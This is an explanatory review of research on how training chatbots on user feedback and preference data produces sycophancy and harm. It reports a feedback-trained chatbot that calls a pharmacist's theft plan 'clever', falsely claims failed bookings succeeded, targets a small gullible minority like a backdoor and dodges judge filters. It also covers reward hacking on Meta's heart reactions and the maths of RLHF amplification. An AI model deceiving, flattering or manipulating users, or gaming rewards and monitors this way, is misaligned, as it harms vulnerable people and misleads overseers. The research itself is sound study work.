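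In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted to take medication from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets. The chatbot, which had been trained on user feedback, called her plan "clever" and told her how to keep anyone from noticing. In other conversations, when a booking failed, the chatbot claimed it had succeeded, raised doubts about the trip, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. It also left out the drawbacks of risky choices and agreed with extreme political opinions. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

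The chatbot learned to lie about bookings because users preferred hearing the lies, which is also why models learn ordinary flattery. The setting rewarded these lies unusually well because the booking tool consistently failed. Williams and colleagues built their environments to show that these behaviours can emerge, and don't claim to estimate how often they would.

### Targeting a small minority

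Few people would reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging them to steal, so in a further experiment Williams and colleagues made most of the therapy users prefer sound advice and only a susceptible minority reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, similar to the notes a memory feature keeps. The profiles of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

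An invented example shows why training favours this. Suppose users rate the two kinds of reply as follows.

| Reply | Rating from a susceptible user | Rating from any other user |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 4 | 8 |
| Encouragement | 9 | 3 |

If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a chatbot that always gives sound advice gets an average rating of 7.92, and one that always encourages people gets 3.12. A chatbot that encourages only the susceptible users gets 8.02, the highest rating available. The company would see its average rating rise by about 1 per cent and have no obvious reason to worry.

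The chatbot also has to identify susceptible users. With these ratings, encouragement gains 5 points with a susceptible user and loses 5 with anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. When 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to make that likely enough. A profile that nearly states that the user is gullible could easily be that strong a clue, but a slightly needy tone in one message probably wouldn't be.

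Williams and colleagues also tested other clues to which users were susceptible, but half of the users in these tests were susceptible, so a much weaker clue was enough. The chatbot learned to target people whose profiles said they liked red rather than blue. When the only clues were faint hints in the opening message, it struggled to tell the groups apart in a single reply but managed in a longer conversation. When the opening messages were identical, it had to work out who was susceptible during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and, by mistake, in 20 per cent of those with users who had never rewarded bad advice.

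The result for 2 per cent of users therefore comes from a setting in which the profile contained a lot of revealing information. Real chatbots can remember months of conversation, but it is unclear how well those records identify users who would reward harmful answers.

### Why standard tests missed the harm

The researchers gave their trained models two sycophancy tests that Sharma and colleagues published in 2023. In the first, the model answers quiz questions that include the user's guess, which may be wrong. In the second, it comments on a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem, and the user sometimes says they wrote it or like it. The researchers also used a third test, from another group, to check for toxic language.

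Training often did not change the test scores, even when every simulated user had rewarded bad answers. The scores also matched the original model's when only 2 per cent of the therapy users had rewarded bad answers. None of the tests included a gambler, a hidden booking error or a profile of a gullible person, and a chatbot that corrects a quiz answer can still encourage a gambler.

The harmful behaviour also appeared in situations that weren't part of training. A model trained only on risky choices also falsely reported that bookings had succeeded. Williams and colleagues compare the targeted behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A test without the trigger will miss the fault, however many questions it contains. Checking real conversations at random is also unreliable if few users are affected. If 2 per cent of users are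 susceptible, a sample of 100 conversations has a 13 per cent chance of including none of them.

When the researchers had the chatbot reason privately before replying, the reasoning almost never led it to drop harmful advice and usually justified the advice as good for the user. They had to use an extreme prompt to get detailed reasoning, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. It would therefore be unwise to infer a motive from the reasoning or for a reviewer to be reassured by it.

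### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to limit the harm by mixing two public collections of safety examples into each round of training on user feedback. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up to 75 per cent of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. The extra training probably taught good behaviour in the situations it covered, while users' ratings continued to reward bad behaviour elsewhere.

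The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general question about harm, a written set of principles, and a harm score from 1 to 5 with a low cut-off. In another version, they kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie that a booking had succeeded. The chatbot learned to discourage people from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A customer who gives up on the trip never discovers that the booking failed. The judge had access to the failed bookings, and its instructions classed hiding an error as deception, but it still let many of these conversations through.

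In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. So even a filter that is right about almost every conversation can leave enough for the model to learn harmful behaviour. A company could also run the judge on finished replies before users see them. This should catch open encouragement to steal, but it would be less useful against subtler harm, such as casting doubt on a holiday.

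Newer remedies may do better. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a study of models trained to persuade, lists methods that add a reward that specifically targets deception or use signals from a model monitoring itself. The booking conversations would be a good test of these methods, because the harm there can take the form of a polite question.

### Chai and longer conversations

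*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2023 test with real users of Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The test used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model far weaker than current chatbots.

Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model on the app's records to predict signs of engagement, such as whether the user would continue the conversation or press the button for a different reply. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app sent the one with the highest score. The chat model never changed, so the experiment shows the effect of selecting replies for engagement rather than training the chat model on it. The researchers intended to retrain the chat model later.

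In a 30-day A/B test, they compared three reward models with the same chatbot sending unselected replies.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

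The reward model that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest extra users, which is further evidence that session length and return visits measure different things. It isn't clear why the other two brought back more. All three reduced requests for a different reply by about the same amount, which is some evidence against the explanation that the other two avoided more of the replies that annoyed people.

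The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the growth in conversations as up to 70 per cent, but the largest gain in the tables is 51 per cent. The text also still contains placeholders where numbers should be.

Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, requests for new replies, star ratings and retention. They didn't report whether the selected replies were more flattering, so the gains could have come from compliments, livelier writing or fewer nonsensical answers. They also didn't ask whether people were better off for returning. Engagement can change for reasons unrelated to what a chatbot writes. In the same paper, adding a one-second delay to each reply shortened conversations by 3 per cent.

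### Meta's training on hearts

Meta used "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of its Meta AI chatbot can put on replies, to train a chat model. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this signal partly because it was linked to retention. If the share of a new user's messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. This is only a correlation, since people who already like the product may both give hearts and come back.

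Users give a heart to only about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues built a set of a million examples in which they raised that share to 10 per cent, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They suggest using the score, alongside checks on facts and safety, to block new models that users would like less. If people give fewer hearts to blunt answers, that rule would also count against a less flattering model.

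They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, both scored by reward models based on paid annotators' judgements. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The table combines results from an A/B test and Meta's internal tests.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in safety test | Replies containing "bye" |
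|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The higher weight raised hearts by 28 per cent and lowered the helpfulness score by 16 per cent. The lower weight raised hearts by 9.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 1 to almost 19 per cent. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats messages as independent although one person can send many.

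Training on heart reactions led to reward hacking. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model trained with the higher weight on hearts began saying goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes in every reply. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Rewarding longer conversations would push a chatbot towards fewer goodbyes and more follow-up questions, so a model's habits depend heavily on which reaction earns the reward.

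Training on users' heart reactions also made the model more cheerful. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual from non-factual answers, and considered it useful only for tone and style. Such a reward gives little protection against pleasant falsehoods, so the helpfulness and safety scores have to guard against them.

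None of this shows that the model became sycophantic. The published measures cover tone, length, helpfulness, safety and refusals, but don't test whether the model agreed more often with users who were wrong. Han and colleagues broke down the A/B results by type of conversation but not by type of user, so the test can't show whether the model treated some people worse than others.

Meta gave users' reactions a smaller role in a separate project that began in January 2024. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were, because the team found users' signals noisy even after heavy filtering. The team also used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes to help select example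 answers for training.

Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. Version 12 reduced it by 2.9 per cent, even though a reward model trained on user traffic rated its replies above its predecessor's 70.7 per cent of the time. The team now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning that training has raised the reward model's scores without making the replies better for users. Between the first version and the last, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 per cent, and preachy replies became less common. These changes could reflect less lecturing, more flattery or both.

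### Are simulated users too easily fooled?

Williams and colleagues could count the model's lies because they knew whether each booking had failed, but their users were simulated. Chai and Meta tested on real users in production, but had no comparable record of whether an answer that pleased a user was also good for them.

Two studies suggest that language models are poor stand-ins for human users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same kind of tasks. The simulators cooperated too readily, showed too little frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing.

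These findings are a good reason not to read the simulated results as forecasts. But Williams and colleagues deliberately gave their simulated users a preference for harmful answers, to study how training on their feedback would change the model. So the objection succeeds only if real users with such preferences are too rare, or too hard to recognise, for a model to learn to identify them. The simulated users in the booking conversations weren't unusually gullible, because a real customer wouldn't see the hidden error either, and might not discover it until they reached the airport.

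Some evidence suggests that training on simulated reactions can produce text that real people prefer. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content, such as false product claims and disinformation, became more common in nine of ten comparisons between trained and untrained models. The largest relative increase, 188.6 per cent, was from a low base, as disinformation in one model's social media posts rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Disinformation fell in the other model's posts.

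El and Zou showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent). This supports using simulated customers to learn what people like. It doesn't show that people rewarded deception, since only 2.6 per cent of that model's pitches misrepresented the product, up from 2.3 per cent before training.

Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues as more direct evidence from real people. It found that RLHF can teach models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions. Users may be easier to mislead than annotators, because a chatbot can learn about the person who will rate it.

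The weight given to users' reactions may matter more than how realistic the simulated users are. In the main simulations, users' ratings were the only reward. Meta also rewarded helpfulness and safety, and it trained on hearts that people had already given, without collecting new reactions after each small change. These differences may explain why Meta's model learned to say goodbye too often, while the model trained on simulated users learned to help a pharmacist steal. Meta's model may also have given a few people bad advice that its tests weren't designed to find. Meta's experiment is the closer comparison for OpenAI's thumbs signal of April 2025, which was also one reward among several.

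### An experiment with real feedback

A company could safely test how far the simulated results apply to real users. It would recruit volunteers, tell them that the chatbot makes mistakes, and give them low-stakes tasks such as booking imaginary trips or getting comments on a short story. The booking tool would fail one time in ten instead of always. Independent judges would grade the stories in advance, so the company could tell when the chatbot overpraised one.

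The company would train four versions of the same model over several rounds, with identical rewards for helpfulness and safety. They would differ only in the user feedback added to the total:

- no user feedback
- thumbs ratings that volunteers give immediately
- ratings that volunteers give after learning whether the booking went through and how the judges graded the story
- ratings from simulated users who read the volunteers' conversations

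The main measures would be how often each version falsely claimed success and how much it overpraised weak stories. If both immediate and simulated ratings made these faults more common, the simulation would have correctly predicted the effect on real people. If only the simulated ratings did, the sceptics would be right about these tasks. If the faults disappeared when volunteers rated with hindsight, companies should collect ratings later or give less weight to immediate ones.

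To test for targeting, the company would note in the first week which volunteers gave a thumbs-up to false or inflated answers. After training, it would give each model the same new requests along with different volunteers' stored histories, and compare the replies. It would not need to send the replies to anyone. If 2 per cent of people were susceptible, the company would need about 21,500 volunteers per version to get the 430 susceptible ones required to detect a rise in false claims from 5 to 10 per cent. Unlike the profiles in the simulation, these histories would contain only the clues that real people leave.

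## Whether preference data is the source of flattery

Flattery is usually attributed to the preferences of people who compare a model's answers. If they tend to pick the agreeable one, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training makes the chat model agree more. Sharma and colleagues found evidence for the first step in 2023, showing that an answer is more likely to be chosen if it matches the user's beliefs. The later steps follow mathematically under some simplifying assumptions. But several studies from 2026 found flattery in models without preference training, or traced it to preferences that no person had expressed.

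### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with a small bias in the reward. They assume that a company maximises the reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible model on those terms gives each answer a probability proportional to:

starting probability × exp(*r*/*β*)

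Here *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. A smaller *β* gives the reward more weight relative to the starting model. (The paper uses *β* for the inverse, so its value rises as the penalty weakens.)

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can agree or correct it. To keep the sums short, suppose also that every agreeing answer earns the same reward and every correction earns the same, with a difference of Δ*r* between them. Dividing the probability of agreeing by the probability of correcting gives:

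new odds of agreeing = starting odds × exp(Δ*r*/*β*)

The raters' choices determine Δ*r*. Developers usually train reward models on the assumption that the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first. If raters prefer agreement 55 per cent of the time, the odds are 55 to 45, and Δ*r* is ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

If a model agrees 30 per cent of the time before training, its odds of agreeing are 0.43. With *β* at 0.5, training multiplies those odds by exp(0.4), or about 1.5, which raises them to 0.64 and the rate of agreement to 39 per cent. A lower *β* means a weaker penalty and a much larger effect.

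| Penalty strength (*β*) | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Rate of agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 96% |

The raters in this example prefer agreement by only 55 to 45, yet the final model agrees almost every time. This is because training favours the highest-scoring answer rather than reproducing the raters' split. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model is small, even a slight preference for agreement is enough to make the model agree on nearly every question.

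The formula can only multiply the model's existing tendency to agree. With *β* at 0.1, a model that starts by agreeing 1 per cent of the time ends at 7 per cent, and one that never agrees stays at zero. So even if raters are biased, how often the model ends up agreeing depends heavily on the earlier stages of training.

In practice, agreeing answers receive a range of rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement with a false belief rises exactly when the average of exp(*r*/*β*) is higher for the starting model's agreeing answers than for its corrections, where *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, the condition reduces to comparing the average rewards. When it is weak, a few very high-scoring answers can determine whether agreement rises.

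For example, suppose that corrections always score 0, that 19 in 20 agreeing answers score −0.2, and that the other 1 in 20 is unusually persuasive and scores 0.5. Agreement then scores worse than correction on average. With *β* at 0.5, training lowers the rate of agreement from 30 to 25 per cent, but with *β* at 0.1 it raises the rate to 76 per cent, because the model learns to give the persuasive answer.

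The researchers also tested real reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They scored the corrections higher on the rest, so training on their scores should make a model less sycophantic on those questions.

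To check this, the team had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence for the amplification step, but it doesn't establish that the reward models' bias came from human raters, since the test began with reward models that were already trained.

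### Cancelling the reward for agreement

If the reward overvalues agreement by a known amount, a company can subtract that amount. In the worked example, it would take 0.20 off the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief, and the model would go on agreeing 30 per cent of the time at every value of *β*. When rewards vary, the right penalty is:

*λ* = *β* × ln(*M*₁/*M*₀)

*M*₁ is the average of exp(*r*/*β*) for agreeing answers, and *M*₀ is the same average for corrections. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to the model the company would have trained without it.

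The penalty stops agreement from increasing but doesn't reduce it below the starting rate. Calculating it separately for every question would take too much computation, so the paper also describes a single penalty for all of them. That version keeps only the average rate steady, so agreement could still rise on some questions if it fell on others.

The company would also need a program that can recognise both a false belief and an answer that endorses it. This is easy when a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, but hard when a user describes a quarrel from one side. A model can also endorse a belief by leaving things out, and it may learn to do so if training penalises only open agreement. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they point to a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by applying a similar penalty when choosing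 the best of several answers.

The mathematics assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of preferences, and training that reaches the exact optimum, none of which holds in practice. Companies also combine several rewards, and one for accuracy can shrink Δ*r* or make it negative. The percentages in the table therefore show how amplification works but can't predict the results of any particular company's training.

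### Flattery before preference training

Doubts about the usual explanation go back to 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models repeat a user's political, philosophical and research opinions. According to Yao and colleagues, they found that large models already did this after the initial training on text, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same behaviour in large versions of Google's PaLM, but reported that training the models to follow instructions increased it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist later reran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models, which have had no post-training, and found little or no sycophancy.

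Yao and colleagues investigated this with 13 open models from five families, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability of each option. This let them measure a model's confidence in its answer separately from the effect of the suggestion.

The distinction matters because a suggestion can sway two models equally without changing the more confident model's answer. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 60 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, so the right option is three times as likely. A suggestion that divides this ratio by three produces a tie. If another model starts with 90 and 2 per cent, the same suggestion reduces the ratio from 45 to 15, and the model keeps its answer.

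Post-training made the models much less likely to change their answers when the suggestion came with the question. But every base model already gave more weight to some suggestions than to others. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two suggestions, the same one had more influence on both the base model and its finished version. For example, a professor's claim usually influenced both more than a claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time".

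The pattern of deference came from initial training, but post-training added much of its strength, widening the differences between suggestions several-fold in three of the model families. Some of what looks like deference in the base models may be simple repetition, because mentioning an option had nearly as much effect as having someone recommend it.

The results were different in conversation. When the researchers replied to a model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while the post-trained ones often dropped them. The finished models abandoned more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they had been least certain. In the Tülu 3 family, the tendency to drop correct answers was strongest immediately after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage.

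Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on three model families after each stage of training. They used SycEval to measure how often a model gives up a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user argues. On the opinion test, which comes from Perez and colleagues, a score of 50 per cent means the model agrees with users no more often than chance. The advice test, ELEPHANT, measures how often a model reassures users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their assumptions. The table gives the scores, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

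| Test | Model | Initial training | SFT | Preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Repeating opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
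| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered sycophancy in four others and left one unchanged, and the average change across all nine was close to zero. The models' scores after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training. The largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the opinion test, came from a stage of reinforcement learning whose rewards are meant to be verifiable.

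The 92 per cent figure slightly understates the importance of preference training, because an unbiased model would still score 50 per cent on the opinion test. Measured from that neutral point, Tülu 3's tendency to repeat opinions grew by about a fifth during preference training. Even so, the table is evidence against the idea that most flattery begins at that stage, because the large jump in the advice scores came earlier, when the models learned to imitate example answers.

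The team then looked for sycophancy in the training data. They compared each model's internal activity when it agreed with a user's opinion with its activity when it disagreed, and used the difference to score the data from each stage. SFT examples scored about as high as preference examples on average, and were 7 to 43 times as numerous, counting repeats. In every family, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT.

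This part of the argument is weaker than the benchmark results. The volume of data is a poor measure of its influence, since InstructGPT changed substantially after training on relatively little data. The highest-scoring datasets also contained many cheerful words, such as "glad" and "fun", so the method may have detected a pleasant tone as well as agreement. In all three families, the preferred answers also scored higher than the rejected ones, as the usual explanation predicts.

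### What people's choices reward

Researchers can also test the usual explanation without training a model, by looking at what people preferred. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with votes from Chatbot Arena and two other public datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, crowd workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment contains choices from annotators in five countries and is meant to capture a range of values.

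An AI grader rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
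| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid claim about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Disputed moral claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. A person who correctly says that whales are mammals should prefer the answer that confirms it. The votes on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena are a clear exception, and of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the closest to what users of a chat product do.

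A weak preference could still have a large effect on training. When one answer in a pair was more agreeable than the other, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena preferred it about 59 per cent of the time. That is more than the 55 per cent in the worked example, although the example concerned only false beliefs and these figures cover every kind of claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that if raters reward agreement mainly when the user is right, a reward model may learn to favour agreement in general, even with users who are wrong. The study didn't train any models on the datasets, so it couldn't measure how often that happens.

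*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ELEPHANT, looked at preference data for personal advice. On average, the models tested offered emotional validation in 76 per cent of their answers, compared with 22 per cent for people who had answered the same questions. The models accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90 per cent of their answers, compared with 60 per cent for people.

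The team then examined 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more hedged, indirect language than the rejected ones. But they were no more likely to accept the user's framing, or to suggest coping with a problem instead of acting on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that a later version of the paper covered four datasets and found significant but small differences.

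These findings suggest that raters reward a gentle manner more than a failure to question the user. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models often accepted users' framing even before post-training. Preference data may therefore better explain why chatbots sound so sympathetic than why they so rarely question a user's framing, such as the claim that a colleague is "difficult".

### Preferences without people

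Preference data can also make a model sycophantic when nobody prefers flattery. Blank and colleagues studied OLMo 3, whose developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the chat model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study could answer correctly, then challenged the answer in 11 different ways. The model abandoned its answer 12 per cent of the time before DPO and 32 per cent afterwards.

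Nothing in the preference data obviously explains the model's sycophancy. Only 4 per cent of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact. The model did not give up a right answer to please the user in any of those 11. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6 per cent of the time. If the model had learned a general lesson about agreement from these choices, it should have become less sycophantic.

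The cause seems to have been the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model wrote better answers, but it was also 22.5 times as likely to give way when challenged. DPO rewarded whatever distinguished the two models, including this tendency to give way, even though none of the examples showed it.

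Swapping the labels confirmed that how often OLMo 3 gave way depended on which answers were marked as preferred. The model gave way 35 per cent of the time when the researchers trained it on these pairs alone, but 0.6 per cent of the time when they marked the small model's answers as preferred. They also trained 15 versions of the model with different pairs of writers, and the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving way accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the results.

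Filtering out the 60,000 examples that a detection method linked most closely to sycophancy left the model just as sycophantic. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a company could discard most of the data and still have the problem. A better remedy is to choose writers that are about equally sycophantic, or to draw answers from many models.

AI judges can introduce flattery more obviously. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking schemes for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each scheme, the researchers then trained a small Llama model to score well with a judge that used either the scheme or its opposite.

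For all 20 values, the model trained to promote the value inappropriately agreed more often than the one trained on its opposite. The average rates were 39.9 and 36.9 per cent, a modest gap that was still growing when training stopped. The team had picked values likely to have this effect; among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a well-meaning marking scheme can encourage flattery, but not how often this happens by accident.

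Both results complicate a suggestion by Shapira and colleagues, who think their analysis supports replacing human raters with explicit rules or AI supervision. That would remove one source of bias, but rules and AI supervision can have their own biases, which may be harder to see.

### Which findings conflict

Differences in test methods explain some of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues found that Tülu 3's base model, Llama 3.1, gave up correct answers 59 per cent of the time, while Yao and colleagues found that the same model usually kept them. Yang and colleagues argued with the model, adding reasons and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues only expressed doubt. When Yao and colleagues named an alternative answer in their reply, the model switched to it about half the time.

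The usual explanation and the study of OLMo 3's neutral-looking data disagree about only one step, the source of the bias. Shapira and colleagues explain how training exaggerates whatever the reward favours, and trace the bias to what raters like. Blank and colleagues found no such preference in OLMo 3's data. The exaggeration could still work in the same way, because the DPO data in effect rewarded the model for resembling the larger Qwen model, which gave in to users more often. Blank and colleagues' result therefore counts against raters' taste as the cause in this case, but not against Shapira and colleagues' formula for the exaggeration.

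Two studies conflict on how much preference training increased OLMo 3's tendency to give up correct answers. Blank and colleagues found that the rate rose from 12 to 32 per cent after that stage, while Yang and colleagues found a rise from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent. The higher starting rate in the second study left less room for an increase, but that can't explain the whole difference, because the odds of giving way more than tripled in the first study and rose by about 15 per cent in the second. The change may have been easier to detect with bare multiple-choice challenges than with longer arguments from users. Running both sets of questions and challenges with a single scoring method would show whether that is the reason.

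Although the three groups tested Tülu 3 in very different ways, each found that preference training made it somewhat less likely to abandon a correct answer. Yang and colleagues also found that preference training made it more likely to repeat users' opinions. So even for one model, there may be no single answer to whether preference training causes sycophancy.

| Study | Source of the preferences | Did it train models? | Main result |
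|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | Public reward models | No | The reward favoured agreement on 30–40% of questions with a user's error or challenge. |
| Cheng and colleagues | Public preference datasets | No, in this analysis | Preferred answers were more validating and indirect. |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Crowd workers, Arena voters and paid annotators | Not on these preferences | People preferred agreement slightly, often where it was appropriate. |
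| Yang and colleagues | Existing training data for open models | No, it tested saved versions | Most sycophancy was present after SFT. |
| Yao and colleagues | Existing training data for open models | No, it tested saved versions | Deference began before post-training, and giving way in conversation began during it. |
| Blank and colleagues | AI models | Yes | The model took on the habits of the preferred answers' writer. |

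### What users' feedback could add

The studies of open models provide less evidence about human preferences than their titles might suggest. According to Blank and colleagues, AI models supplied the preferences for Tülu 3 and nearly all of those for OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues relied on these two families and one other to argue that people's preferences are not mainly to blame for flattery. If preference training did little to those models, that may be because it hardly reflected people's tastes. Yang and colleagues did score one collection of human preferences, from Stanford, and found that it ranked below the models' own training data for sycophancy. This evidence is useful but indirect, since they didn't train a model on the collection.

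None of the six studies trained a model on feedback from a commercial chat product. Chatbot Arena comes closest, but its voters visit to compare unnamed models. A ChatGPT user may have months of history with the product and may want its approval. Williams and colleagues showed with simulated users that feedback alone can teach a model to please people in harmful ways, but how strongly real users' feedback has this effect is still an open question.

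Feedback from users may encourage sycophancy more than feedback from paid raters does. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a model will become more sycophantic if the person who wrote the request also judges the answers. That person may believe a mistake in the request and prefer an answer that confirms it, while an independent rater is more likely to notice the mistake. The votes on invalid moral claims fit this conjecture, since Arena users favoured agreement far more than HH-RLHF's crowd workers, who only imagined that they had written the request. But across all claims the crowd workers favoured agreement slightly more, and the two groups judged different questions and answers.

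A company could test the conjecture with pairs of answers its users have already judged. It would remove personal details and ask independent raters to judge the same pairs. It would then train two copies of one model in the same way, one on the users' choices and the other on the raters' choices. If the copy trained on users' choices agreed with more false claims, the difference would come from who judged the answers, because the requests and answers would be the same.

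In the worked example, SFT could explain why the model initially agrees with false beliefs 30 per cent of the time, and a thumbs-up reward could explain why that figure then rises to 39 or 76 per cent. Estimating the effect of OpenAI's thumbs signal in April 2025 would require the starting rate of agreement, the strength of users' preference for agreement, and the signal's weight relative to other signals, but OpenAI has published none of these.

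## Whether flattery builds up across model generations

A company that releases a flattering model can correct it in the next version. The feedback loop does more damage if each model starts at its predecessor's level of flattery and adds to it. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases in general do build up this way. It claims that biased answers shape people's decisions, that the results flow back into the text and feedback used for training, and that each new model therefore embodies the distortions "more deeply than the last".

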